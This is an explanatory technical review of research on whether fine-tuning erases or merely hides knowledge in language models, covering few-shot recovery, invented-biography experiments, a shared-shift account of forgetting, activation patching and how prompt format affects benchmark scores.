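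The sign of *D* also depends on the zero-shot prompt. The table uses a prompt that includes "Let's think step-by-step". Munjal and colleagues also tried a direct prompt without that sentence, and the fine-tuned Kimi-K2 then scored 38.0% instead of 70.1%. With the direct prompt as the zero-shot baseline, *D* would be 23.6 points for Kimi-K2, 17.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 10.8 for Llama 3 70B, whereas all three are negative in the table. The sentence that makes this difference contains no medicine or arithmetic. The base models' scores are identical under both prompts, so the researchers may have run those models only once and used the results twice.

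### A recovery with no base model to compare

A steep few-shot gain can look like evidence of hidden knowledge even without a base model for comparison. In a news-sorting test by Dwivedi and Soni, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.525 with no examples and 0.865 with one, a difference far too large to be sampling error on 200 articles. Dwivedi and Soni infer that the model "possesses the underlying classification knowledge" but cannot express it until an example shows the format.

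That may well be true, but it isn't evidence of what fine-tuning did, because all five models in the study were chat models. Meta has also released the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, and if that version's score rose by as much with one example, *D* would be zero. The test also depends little on stored facts, because each article was in the prompt and the model only had to choose among four topics.

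The size of the gain depended heavily on the number of examples. F1 stayed above 0.83 with two, three and five examples, then fell to 0.553 with eight. Comparing only zero and eight examples would have shown a gain of 0.028 instead of 0.34. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model and led to malformed answers.

They counted unreadable answers as errors but don't report how many Llama 3.1 8B gave, though they report that Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gave none. They suppose that Llama's zero-shot replies either avoided choosing a label or were too wordy for the program to read. The missing rate would help test this explanation. They also cut off every reply after 20 tokens, so a wordy answer may have ended before it reached the label, in which case no extraction program could have recovered it.

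They say the extraction fault in Llama 3.3 70B arose because the original program missed labels inside longer sentences, but the code they print searches for each label anywhere in the reply, regardless of case. It should have found "World" in the sentence they give as a typical failure. That sentence is also too long for their 20-token limit. The corrected scores may still be right, but the printed code cannot explain why the original ones were so low.

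### Trivia answers that came back

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the retention argument more directly in *Knowing but Not Saying*, and they test it on facts. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions, using responses that gave the correct option and an explanation. On TriviaQA, the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. A score that gives partial credit for shared words fell less, from 71.0 to 56.6, so some of the exact-match loss came from answers that contained the right words along with others.

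Chen and colleagues then took 300 trivia questions that the base model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had got wrong. In 77.3% of them, the fault was the answer's format or length. With four examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90.0% of the 300 correctly. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the failures were not "irreversible knowledge erasure".

This is good evidence that most of those facts survived. An open trivia question offers no options to guess from, so a model that had lost the answers could not get 270 of 300 right after seeing four unrelated examples. About 232 of the 300 failures were problems of format or length, so at least 38 or so of the recoveries came from the other 68 or so failures. Those other failures included wrong answers and refusals, but also valid answers that the exact-match rule had rejected, so it is unknown how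 many real errors the examples corrected.

The gain difference adds nothing to this evidence, because the choice of questions guarantees that it will be large. Without examples, the base model scores 100% on these 300 questions and the fine-tuned model scores zero. The base model cannot gain anything, so *D* must be at least 90 points once the fine-tuned model recovers 90%. Chen and colleagues don't report the base model's score with the same four examples. The sample also leaves out questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without examples, some of which it might get wrong with them.

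Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in models that had received further training on computer code. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when questioned in a zero-shot chat format. This was partly because a model might answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. The models appeared to have forgotten much less when given few-shot prompts. Harmon and colleagues concluded that measures of forgetting can vary greatly with the prompt, especially after training on a narrow task. They did not publish the four accuracies.

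### Fine-tuning that teaches the use of examples

A fine-tuned model may also gain more from examples because its training prompts contained examples. Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, trained GPT-4o-mini, which was already a chat model, to grade students' short answers. The training prompts included 1 to 40 graded answers from the same lesson, to teach the model to infer a new lesson's marking standard from examples.

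Walsh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on a lesson about diodes that they had kept out of the training data. The model started well below the base model and caught up as the number of examples grew, while the base model's score stayed flat. This is the same pattern as on GSM8K, but recovered knowledge is a poor explanation for it here. They had trained the model to rely on the examples instead of its own prior judgement, so a low score without examples is unsurprising. The result comes from 50 student answers on one lesson. Across all three test lessons, the fine-tuned model's F1 rose only slightly faster than the base model's.

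### Tests where every answer is readable

If unreadable answers fully explained the pattern, it should disappear when an evaluator compares the probabilities of the permitted answers. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) used that method for the classification tasks in a Maltese benchmark. It tested 55 models with no examples and with one, and it reports both scores for both models in at least 17 pairs of an original model and its fine-tuned version. Nine of these pairs match BLOOM and mT5 models with their fine-tuned versions, BLOOMZ and mT0. The paper does not calculate gain differences, so the values below were calculated from its scores for the other eight, newer pairs. The topic task asks for the subject of a text.

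| Maltese, F1 (0–100) | Sentiment: base, zero-shot → 1 example | Sentiment: fine-tuned, zero-shot → 1 example | Sentiment *D* | Topic *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.8 → 36.3 | 31.8 → 66.2 | 41.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.9 → 60.2 | 28.0 → 72.2 | 16.9 | −10.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.0 → 80.6 | 37.3 → 79.9 | −12.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.0 → 30.5 | 27.0 → 70.2 | 38.7 | 9.8 |
| Salamandra 2B | 59.0 → 26.0 | 75.4 → 76.1 | 33.7 | 1.1 |
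| Salamandra 7B | 27.0 → 79.3 | 73.4 → 65.1 | −60.6 | −10.7 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 28.6 → 52.2 | 28.0 → 69.0 | 17.4 | 29.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 58.5 → 77.4 | 68.1 → 78.9 | −8.1 | −2.9 |

*D* is positive for five of these eight pairs on each task, so the pattern can occur without any extraction problem. But it is far from consistent, since *D* is negative for eight of the nine BLOOM and mT5 pairs on sentiment and for five on topic. The topic test had only 204 items, and if F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, the margin of error on *D* would be about 13 points. Only EuroLLM 1.7B's value in the table is clearly outside that margin. On sentiment, Llama 2 7B is the only fine-tuned model that starts far behind its base model, and most of the others had no clear loss that an example could reverse.

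Readable answers can still be a poor guide to what a model knows. At least ten models scored exactly 26.0 on sentiment without examples, which is the score a model would get if it gave every text the same label and 35% of the texts had that label. One of these models, the Llama 3 8B base model, rose to 80.6 with a single example. It could evidently judge sentiment in Maltese, but the scoring method detected almost none of this ability without an example.

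The failures were even starker in the translation tests, where the models had to write text. Asked to translate from English into Maltese without an example, both versions of EuroLLM 9B scored 0.0 on a 100-point measure of how much of the text matches a reference translation. Even a bad translation would normally share some letter sequences with the reference, so the models probably wrote nothing usable. With one example, the base model scored 47.1 and the fine-tuned model 60.4. Since both started at zero, *D* is just the fine-tuned model's 13.3-point lead once both had begun to translate.

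Micallef and Borg write that models sometimes need examples "to access their Maltese knowledge", but they base this on averages over groups of differently trained models rather than on how fine-tuning changed any one model. They left BLOOMZ and mT0 out of their average gains because examples made those models worse. Lee and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning for zero-shot questions can lower few-shot accuracy.

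## Can fine-tuning hide knowledge without erasing it?

Researchers rarely know which facts a model had stored before fine-tuning, so they can't be certain what it has lost. Several groups avoid this problem by training models on facts about invented people. These facts appear nowhere else, so a model that can still state them after fine-tuning must have retained them from its earlier training.

### Retraining on half of the old questions

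In the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the model had learned to answer nearly all questions about its original invented people correctly before the last round of fine-tuning introduced new ones. After 150 training steps on the new people, its accuracy on the old ones had fallen to about 10%, and it rose to only about 20% over the tens of thousands of steps that followed. The speed of the fall doesn't prove that the facts survived, though it would be strange if 150 steps could destroy what the model had learned in 80,000 steps of pretraining.

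Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from many points in training. They retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the round scored 96%.

This result is evidence of retained knowledge because the model was retrained on one half of the old questions and tested on the other. If it had been retrained on all of them and then asked the same ones again, it could have scored high by relearning the answers. But knowing that Curtis Chase Emley was born on 28 May 1952 doesn't help the model work out another invented person's birthday. Retraining on one half could teach the model how to answer such questions again, but it couldn't supply the answers to the other half, so those must still have been in the weights. A model that had never learned them would have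 scored close to zero.

The scores of about 10% and 20% before retraining count an answer as right if its first token is right, while the 96% after retraining requires the whole answer to match. This makes the recovery more impressive, since a fully correct answer must also start correctly. When Zheng and colleagues required a full match from the model without retraining, it scored 11% at the end of the round. Retraining therefore restored about 85 of the 89 points that the model had lost.

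Both rounds of fine-tuning used questions and answers, so a change of answer format probably does not explain the fall. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a loss of task alignment. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier training on the old questions, but raised the model's error on those questions. They concluded that the new training was undoing the old alignment. The lower layers seemed especially important. When they kept the bottom layers fixed during the last round, final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to as much as 44%, and the model still learned about the new people. Mixing in a fifth of the old data raised that accuracy to 77%.

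But calling what the retraining restored "task alignment" doesn't explain why learning about new people should stop a model from recalling old ones. Palit and colleagues have since proposed a mechanism for this.

### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

Palit and colleagues pretrained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, then gave people in A answers from the first half and people in B answers from the second. If Boston was in the first half, for example, some people in A might come from Boston but nobody in B would. Once the model could recall every fact, they fine-tuned it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from the second half.

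In a standard transformer, recall of A fell to 53% within 30 steps (which Palit and colleagues call the collapse), climbed back to 93% (the recovery), then slowly declined to 75% (the erosion). The model trained only on the new people throughout, so it can't have relearned the facts about A. Recall of B, whose answers came from the same half as the new people's, barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was no collapse, only a slow decline to 94% after 1,000 steps.

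Palit and colleagues ran most of their analysis on a simpler transformer without MLP blocks, which researchers often treat as a network's store of facts. In this model, recall of A fell to 12%, but for 86% of the facts, the right answer still scored highest among the first-half answers. When the model got a fact wrong, it had usually ranked a second-half answer above the right one.

So the same model, at the same moment, could score 12% or 86% depending on which answers the evaluator compared. The competing answers were also cities, universities and employers, which a scoring program could have read and correctly marked wrong, so the form of the answers didn't cause the failure.

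### How a shared shift hides old facts

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network that works as an associative memory. It takes a key, which stands for the person and attribute in the question, and returns a value, which stands for the answer. The key for fact *i* is a vector,

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to that fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Keys in a real model share structure because, for example, all questions about hometowns resemble each other. The network multiplies the key by a matrix of weights to get a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, a step called normalization, and uses a second matrix to turn it into a score for each possible answer.

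Training on a new fact changes $W_1$, which also moves the hidden states of all facts with similar keys. To a good approximation, the hidden state of an old fact *a* moves at the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B,$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact *a* is, so all the old hidden states move together. The new answers all come from the second half, so the errors have one thing in common: correcting any of them means raising the scores of second-half answers.

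Suppose the correct answer for someone in A is Boston, and the model originally gives Boston a score of 8, Chicago 5 and Nairobi 3. Nairobi is in the second half. If the shared shift adds 6 to every second-half answer, Nairobi now scores 9 and the model gets the question wrong. But Boston is still 3 points ahead of Chicago. The model has kept its knowledge about this person, and subtracting 6 from the second-half scores would make Boston the top answer again.

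Normalization makes the collapse worse. The hidden state has a fixed length, so as the shared part grows, the part specific to each fact shrinks. In simulations with 128 facts in each group, recall of A fell to 17%, but the right answer still ranked first within its own half for 93% of the facts.

Normalization also produces the recovery. Let *s* be the size of the shared shift and $\sigma$ the size of the fact-specific part of the new facts' hidden states. If both are the same for all new facts, then

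$$\dot{s} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}},$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the hidden state. The two $\bar{\gamma}$ terms measure how strongly each part of the hidden state favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions: $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}}$ for the shared direction and $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}$ for the fact-specific part. Whether the shift grows or shrinks depends only on the sign of the expression in brackets.

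At first, the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and the shift grows. The shared direction can only help the model narrow the answers to the correct half, so $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}}$ soon drops to around zero. Then the model learns the individual new facts and $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive. The large shift now interferes with the new facts too, because it obscures the information that distinguishes one person from another. Training therefore shrinks the shift, and as a side effect the model recovers many of the facts about A. Without normalization, the $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}$ term disappears from the equation and the model never recovers the old facts.

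The recovery is incomplete for two reasons. The shift shrinks more slowly as the model's errors on the new facts disappear, so some of it remains. Fine-tuning also biases the second matrix toward the new answers, and normalization doesn't reverse that.

Erosion instead happens because every correction also moves each old hidden state by a small amount that differs from state to state, depending on chance overlaps between its key and the new keys. Nothing reverses these movements, so they build up for as long as the new facts produce errors. The network's mistakes fit this account. When it got a fact about A wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer to the new fact with the most similar key as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

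When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared part of every weight update, recall of A never collapsed, but it still eroded slowly. After 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% for a network trained normally. Restoring access would therefore not have protected the facts from this erosion.

They also mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training data. At the low point, recall of the other 112 was 50% instead of 17%, because the repeated facts counteracted a shift that affected all the old facts. Final recall of the 112 improved less, from 54% to 62%. This may help explain why Zheng and colleagues could restore accuracy on one half of their old questions by retraining on the other half.

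### Removing the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues also tested this explanation on the transformers, since it might not hold in networks larger than the tiny one. For each attribute, they calculated how much fine-tuning had changed each possible answer's score, on average, across all the people in A. They then subtracted these average changes from the fine-tuned model's scores. This raised recall of A at the low point from 53% to 99% in the transformer of the usual design.

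This is strong evidence that the facts survived, for much the same reason that Zheng and colleagues' split is. The correction was identical for everyone in A, so the information about which person came from Boston had to come from the fine-tuned model's own scores.

The timing of the recovery also fits the explanation. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in the simpler transformer, the low point came anywhere between step 34 and step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. Learning the new facts, rather than the number of training steps, seems to end the collapse. With fewer new people, the model had learned a larger share of the new facts by the low point, as in the small network.

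They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, trained on real text. The old facts were 422 real-world facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. They fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of new facts. One set described 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages. The other linked real products to manufacturers that the model hadn't learned.

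Questions about real facts vary too much in wording for a single average correction to work, so Palit and colleagues edited the weights instead. They compared each of 112 weight matrices with its state before fine-tuning and removed the strongest direction of change (the top singular component). This direction typically accounted for about 15% of the squared size of the change. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. Before fine-tuning, OLMo recalled 87% of the old facts.

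| New facts | Training steps | Old facts: fine-tuned | Old facts: strongest direction removed | Old facts: random direction removed | New facts: before → after removing the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% → 66% |

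After 80 steps of fine-tuning on the invented people, the model had lost 59 points on the old facts. Removing the strongest direction restored 49 of those points, and the random edits had no effect.

The results for product facts suggest that the shape of a forgetting curve is not reliable evidence of erasure. When the model was trained on these facts, its recall of the old facts kept declining and never recovered by itself, as it would if they were being erased. Yet after 400 steps, the edit restored 24 of the 32 lost points. Palit and colleagues think the shift persisted because a product's type is a clue to its maker, as a car model is to its carmaker. On their account, the shared direction remained useful for the new facts, so training did not remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and that they tested only one pretrained model.

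The edit is weaker evidence than the average correction in the transformers because it moves the model partway back to its original weights. It also removes much of what the model has just learned, as the last column shows. Palit and colleagues therefore compared the edited model with the ordinary fine-tuned model at an earlier step, when both had learned the same share of the new product facts. At 21%, 34% and 66% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88%, 88% and 79% of the old ones, and the ordinary model recalled 81%, 73% and 72%. The edit does more than undo some of the training, but its advantage in these matched comparisons is 7 to 15 points, well below the 24 points in the table.

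The OLMo experiment also contains a small format effect. During about the first 30 steps, before the collapse, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. The model had started with 54 of the 422 facts wrong, but for 47 of these it already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers and only scored some continuation that wasn't an answer higher. All the facts that became correct were among those 47. Fine-tuning had taught the model to give an answer at that point in the sentence, which raised measured recall without adding knowledge about the old facts.

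### An earlier interpretation of the collapse

A year earlier, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar collapse in *How do language models learn facts?* They pretrained a model on 64,000 invented people and fine-tuned it on new ones. Performance on the original people fell sharply in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. They concluded that early fine-tuning had erased much of the old knowledge.

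They reached this conclusion partly because fine-tuning hardly changed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws information from. A disruption to these patterns could have explained the collapse even if the stored facts were mostly intact. They also reproduced the collapse in a small network without attention, which suggested that fine-tuning was corrupting the stored associations themselves.

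Nicolas Zucchet, the first author of that study, also co-wrote the 2026 work, which offers another explanation for the stable attention patterns. In the simpler of their two transformers, Palit and colleagues restored different groups of weights to their original values. Restoring the weights that determine where attention goes removed only 11% of the shared shift, while restoring those that determine what information attention passes on removed 84%. A model can therefore attend to the right words and still fail to recall a fact, because fine-tuning has added the same bias to whatever it retrieves.

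The small network in the 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues also lacked normalization, the component that Palit and colleagues argue makes recovery possible. It used a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. When Palit and colleagues replaced the normalization in their own small network with a ReLU, recall of the old facts collapsed and did not recover. The comparison isn't exact, however, because Zucchet and colleagues used random keys with no built-in shared part.

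In their 2025 study, Zucchet and colleagues mostly tracked the model's loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable. The loss on the original people rose close to the level of a model that knows nothing about any individual. But they acknowledge in an appendix that accuracy stayed above zero, so some knowledge remained. Mixing old data into the fine-tuning restored some of the lost performance. That data covered the same people as the test, so the result doesn't show whether the model regained access to the old facts or learned them again. Distinguishing the two would have required a split like Zheng and colleagues'.

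The shared shift may not fully explain the earlier collapse either. Zucchet and colleagues apparently generated the new people the same way as the old ones, so the new answers should have covered the whole range of possibilities. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, new answers of this kind caused slow forgetting and no collapse. The same doubt applies to Zheng and colleagues' biographies. Their retraining test still shows that the facts survived, but something else may have caused the sudden fall in accuracy.

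### Bypassing layers and removing neurons

Earlier researchers had found hidden knowledge by intervening in a model's internal activity. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a simple probe, KEEN. It estimates how many questions about a person or thing a model will answer correctly, using only the model's internal activity as it processes the name. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia passages about one subject at a time. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but the probe's estimates for them stayed about the same.

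If the probe was right, the information was still present and something later in the network was blocking it. Gottesman and Geva tested this on 85 subjects for which average accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24%. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Using a technique called activation patching, the researchers took the fine-tuned model's internal activity for the subject's name from a layer about two-thirds of the way through and inserted it into the second-to-last layer, bypassing those in between. Accuracy rose by 24 points, almost to its original level. It rose by 27 points when they instead passed the fine-tuned model's activity for the whole question to the last layers of the original model. They concluded that the later layers of the fine-tuned model suppress information that the earlier layers still carry.

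These figures probably overstate how much knowledge patching recovered. Gottesman and Geva tried patching from each of four layers and counted a question as correct if any of them gave the right answer, so the patched model had four chances at each question. On questions about *A Whole New World*, it scored 80%, twice the original model's score. Knowledge hidden by fine-tuning can't account for all of that unless the original model was also failing to use some of what it knew. The 85 subjects came from a single fine-tuned model, and Gottesman and Geva chose them because accuracy had fallen and the probe's estimate had not. The result therefore can't show how often lost answers are recoverable.

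Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied abilities instead of facts. They trained small models to count how often a letter such as *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, there was always one more *b* than *a*, so a model could answer those questions correctly by counting the *a*s and adding one.

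The models seemed to learn this shortcut when they had seen little counting of *b* in pretraining. They got much worse at reporting the number of *a*s, as if they had forgotten how. But with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of this ability and made the models worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small, localised change a "wrapper" around an existing ability. A simple classifier could also still predict the number of *a*s from the models' internal activity. The classifier did worse when the learning rate was higher and the models had seen little counting of *b* in pretraining, so the original ability doesn't always survive so well.

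Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on models that had learned to write children's stories with plot twists. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. In one version, only 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

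The control shows how quickly a model can learn the skill without having had it before. The samples seem to have been tiny, though. All but one of the percentages in this set of results correspond to a whole number of stories out of 16. If there were 16 stories, 56% and 31% would be nine and five of them. The models' loss gives some further support, since it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level that the control models never reached.

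### From interventions to worked examples

The biography experiments, especially the recovery tests with held-out people and the average correction, show that a model can fail to give an answer that its weights still contain. This makes it plausible that larger few-shot gains after fine-tuning reflect retained knowledge. But none of these experiments brought the old facts back by adding worked examples to a prompt. Zheng and colleagues retrained their models, Jain and colleagues retrained theirs or removed neurons, Palit and colleagues corrected the model's scores or edited its weights, and Gottesman and Geva rerouted its internal activity.

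A prompt can't change the weights, but it might counteract a shared shift. If Palit and colleagues had put a few solved questions about people in A before each test question, the first-half answers in those examples might have raised the scores of first-half answers in general. Boston could then have overtaken Nairobi again, even if no example mentioned Boston. Examples do affect a model's internal activity, partly through function vectors, which represent the task that the examples demonstrate. Palit and colleagues report no such test, so it is unknown whether this effect would be strong enough to offset the shift.

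It is also unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning produces this kind of shift. Palit and colleagues taught their models new facts with answers from a restricted set. The models in Munjal and colleagues' comparison were trained on a much more varied task, following instructions, and were tested on grade-school mathematics. Chen and colleagues' trivia test is more relevant because it involved real facts and because few-shot examples restored most of the answers. But most of the failures in that test were problems of format or length.

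A single fine-tuning run can have several effects. In the OLMo run with invented people, the model's score on old facts first rose because the model had learned where to put an answer. By step 80, the score had fallen far below its starting point, mainly because the model had lost access to facts it still stored. By step 400, some access had returned, but the edit restored less than before, which suggests that the facts themselves had slowly begun to erode. A few-shot gain at any of these points would not, on its own, show which of these changes the examples had offset.

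## Can prompt format alone produce the larger gain?

Prompt format alone can, in principle, produce the larger gain. If fine-tuning leaves a model's facts intact but makes it give many zero-shot answers in a form the scorer can't read, few-shot examples that restore the answer format will raise its score much more than the base model's.

Separate experiments support different parts of this account. Some show that worked examples mostly convey the format of an answer, and others show that fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to answer in the expected format.

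### What worked examples convey

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review to label. The four examples can supply:

- the answer form, which is one word straight after "Sentiment:"
- the set of labels, which excludes "good", "mixed" and star ratings
- the kind of input, which is short film reviews
- the reasoning style, which is to answer at once without an explanation
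- the mapping from question to answer, or which reviews count as positive

Only the mapping depends on the labels being correct, so researchers can test its importance by scrambling them. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six early language models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels in 16 examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. When every label was wrong, the examples still gave 92% to 100% of their usual benefit, though GPT-J did much worse on classification.

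Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from unrelated text, most models lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from the input. Giving only inputs or only labels was about as bad as giving no examples. But in one case, random sentences paired with random labels from the right set kept 95% of the gain.

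The evaluators compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, so unreadable answers did not cause these effects. Prompt format can therefore affect scores even when every answer is readable.

This result does not hold in every setting. Min and colleagues found a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for GPT-J on one set of financial sentences, and they cite a study in which reversed labels substantially hurt performance. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that other researchers later concluded that how much correct labels matter depends on the experimental set-up.

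The effect of prompt format also depends on a model's training. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts with no instructions and with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to work out from the examples what each label meant. On eleven new tasks of this kind, the 62-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 60.3%, where random guessing gives 42.4%.

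Wei and colleagues also reversed the labels, so that a model had to call a positive review "negative" to be correct. Pretrained models could do this to some extent. Instruction-tuned models scored far below chance because they kept giving the ordinary label. Symbol tuning raised their accuracy by 26.5 to 34 points, to around chance or slightly above. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore seems to make models rely less on how the examples pair inputs with labels, which is consistent with prompt format producing the larger gain. After symbol tuning, a larger few-shot gain could instead come from learning the task in the prompt.

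### Splitting the gain question by question

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the few-shot gain comes from form. They tested four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT, on nine classification tasks, both with no examples and with five. They sorted the replies by whether they contained a valid label that the scoring program recognised, a valid label in a form it did not recognise (such as "none-entailment"), or no valid label.

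The gain in accuracy then splits into three parts. One is the net number of right answers gained because replies moved from an invalid label to a valid one. Another is the same count for replies whose label had been valid but unrecognised. The last covers replies that the program could read both times:

$$\frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} - n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N},$$

where *N* is the number of questions. The two parts that concern form were positive for every model and task, and they made up much of the total gain. The last part was small and unstable. Examples corrected many readable answers but spoiled a comparable number, and on hate-speech detection and topic sorting the net effect was negative for every model tested.

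Long and colleagues got about the same gain from correctly formed answers with an instruction that listed the permitted labels as with examples. Wrong labels in the examples did not reduce this gain. However, the method counts some lucky guesses as part of the gain. On a task with two labels, a model that switches from an invalid reply to a random valid one will be right half the time.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case on GSM8K. Its prompts told instruction-tuned models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. A widely used scoring program ignored the box and took the last number in the reply, so it marked down many zero-shot answers. Models scored higher with eight examples.

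Cheng and colleagues then replaced every question and solution in the examples with "xxx". The examples still helped as long as each ended with "So the answer is". When the researchers blanked out that phrase too, scores fell back to the zero-shot level. After they corrected the program to read the box, the stronger models scored about the same or higher without examples.

Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still gained from examples under the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues think the examples supplied reasoning steps that these models struggled to produce alone. They tested no base models, whose outputs they found unstable, so their results don't compare gains before and after fine-tuning. Munjal and colleagues' large fine-tuned models had poor zero-shot scores on GSM8K, which may have a similar cause, but that study extracted answers differently, so the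 same correction would not apply.

Few-shot examples can change which questions a model gets right even when the overall score stays nearly unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples. With eight examples, it solved 92 of the problems it had missed but got 91 others wrong that it had previously solved, for a total of 182 errors.

That turnover matters for experiments that test examples only on questions a model has failed. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected GSM8K problems that four small chat models had got wrong. They then retested the models with one randomly chosen solved problem, translated into another language, placed before each question. The models solved between 14% and 50% of the problems. Ren and colleagues point out that even an unrelated problem can demonstrate the reasoning and answer format. But they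 did not retest the problems the models had first solved, so some of this recovery may be the same turnover.

### How fine-tuning damages the answer form

Ren and colleagues also explain how training on one task can change the form of a model's answers on another. For a prompt whose correct next token is *y*, they define

$$g = e_y - \pi,$$

where $\pi$ lists the probability that the model gives each token, and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training on the prompt pushes the token scores in the direction of *g*. A training step on token *u* changes the log-probability of the correct token *o* in another prompt by roughly

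$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta\,(g_o^\top g_u)(h_o^\top h_u) + \text{a term for the earlier layers}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the two *h* vectors are the model's internal states for the two prompts. A negative value means that learning *u* makes *o* less likely.

Suppose that after an MMLU question the model gives the correct letter, B, a probability of 95% and the word "To" 3%, so "To" has a *g* of −0.03. Suppose also that a GSM8K solution in the training data begins "To solve this" and the model had given "To" a probability of 40% there, so its *g* is 0.6. The product of the two *g* values is −0.018, so this training step slightly lowers the probability of B in the MMLU prompt.

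One such step has almost no effect. But thousands of solutions begin in similar ways, so the small effects add up, and the model increasingly starts a worked solution where it used to answer with a letter. The effect is stronger when the model's internal states for the two prompts are similar, as they tend to be when both prompts use the same layout. Ren and colleagues call this change in how the model responds "erosion", but Palit and colleagues used the word for something different, the slow loss of facts.

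To measure the drift, they fine-tuned three chat models on 50,000 mathematics problems whose solutions ended with a boxed answer. They then asked the models MMLU questions and told them to return only A, B, C or D. They scored MMLU in two ways, by extracting answers from the replies and by comparing the probabilities of the options.

| Before → after fine-tuning | Replies that broke the letter-only rule | MMLU accuracy, extracted answers | MMLU accuracy, option probabilities |
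|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.5% → 99.9% | 54.5% → 47.9% | 60.1% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% → 63.7% | 69.4% → 68.1% | 70.7% → 69.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9% → 88.1% | 55.4% → 52.2% | 62.3% → 60.7% |

After fine-tuning, about two-thirds of Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies to MMLU questions contained a boxed answer, although the questions did not ask for one. A scoring program that accepted only a bare letter would have given the model almost zero. Its score fell by only 6.6 points when the evaluators extracted answers from longer replies, and by 1.2 points when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. The combined probability of those letters had fallen from 95% to 20%, but the correct letter was usually still the most probable of the four.

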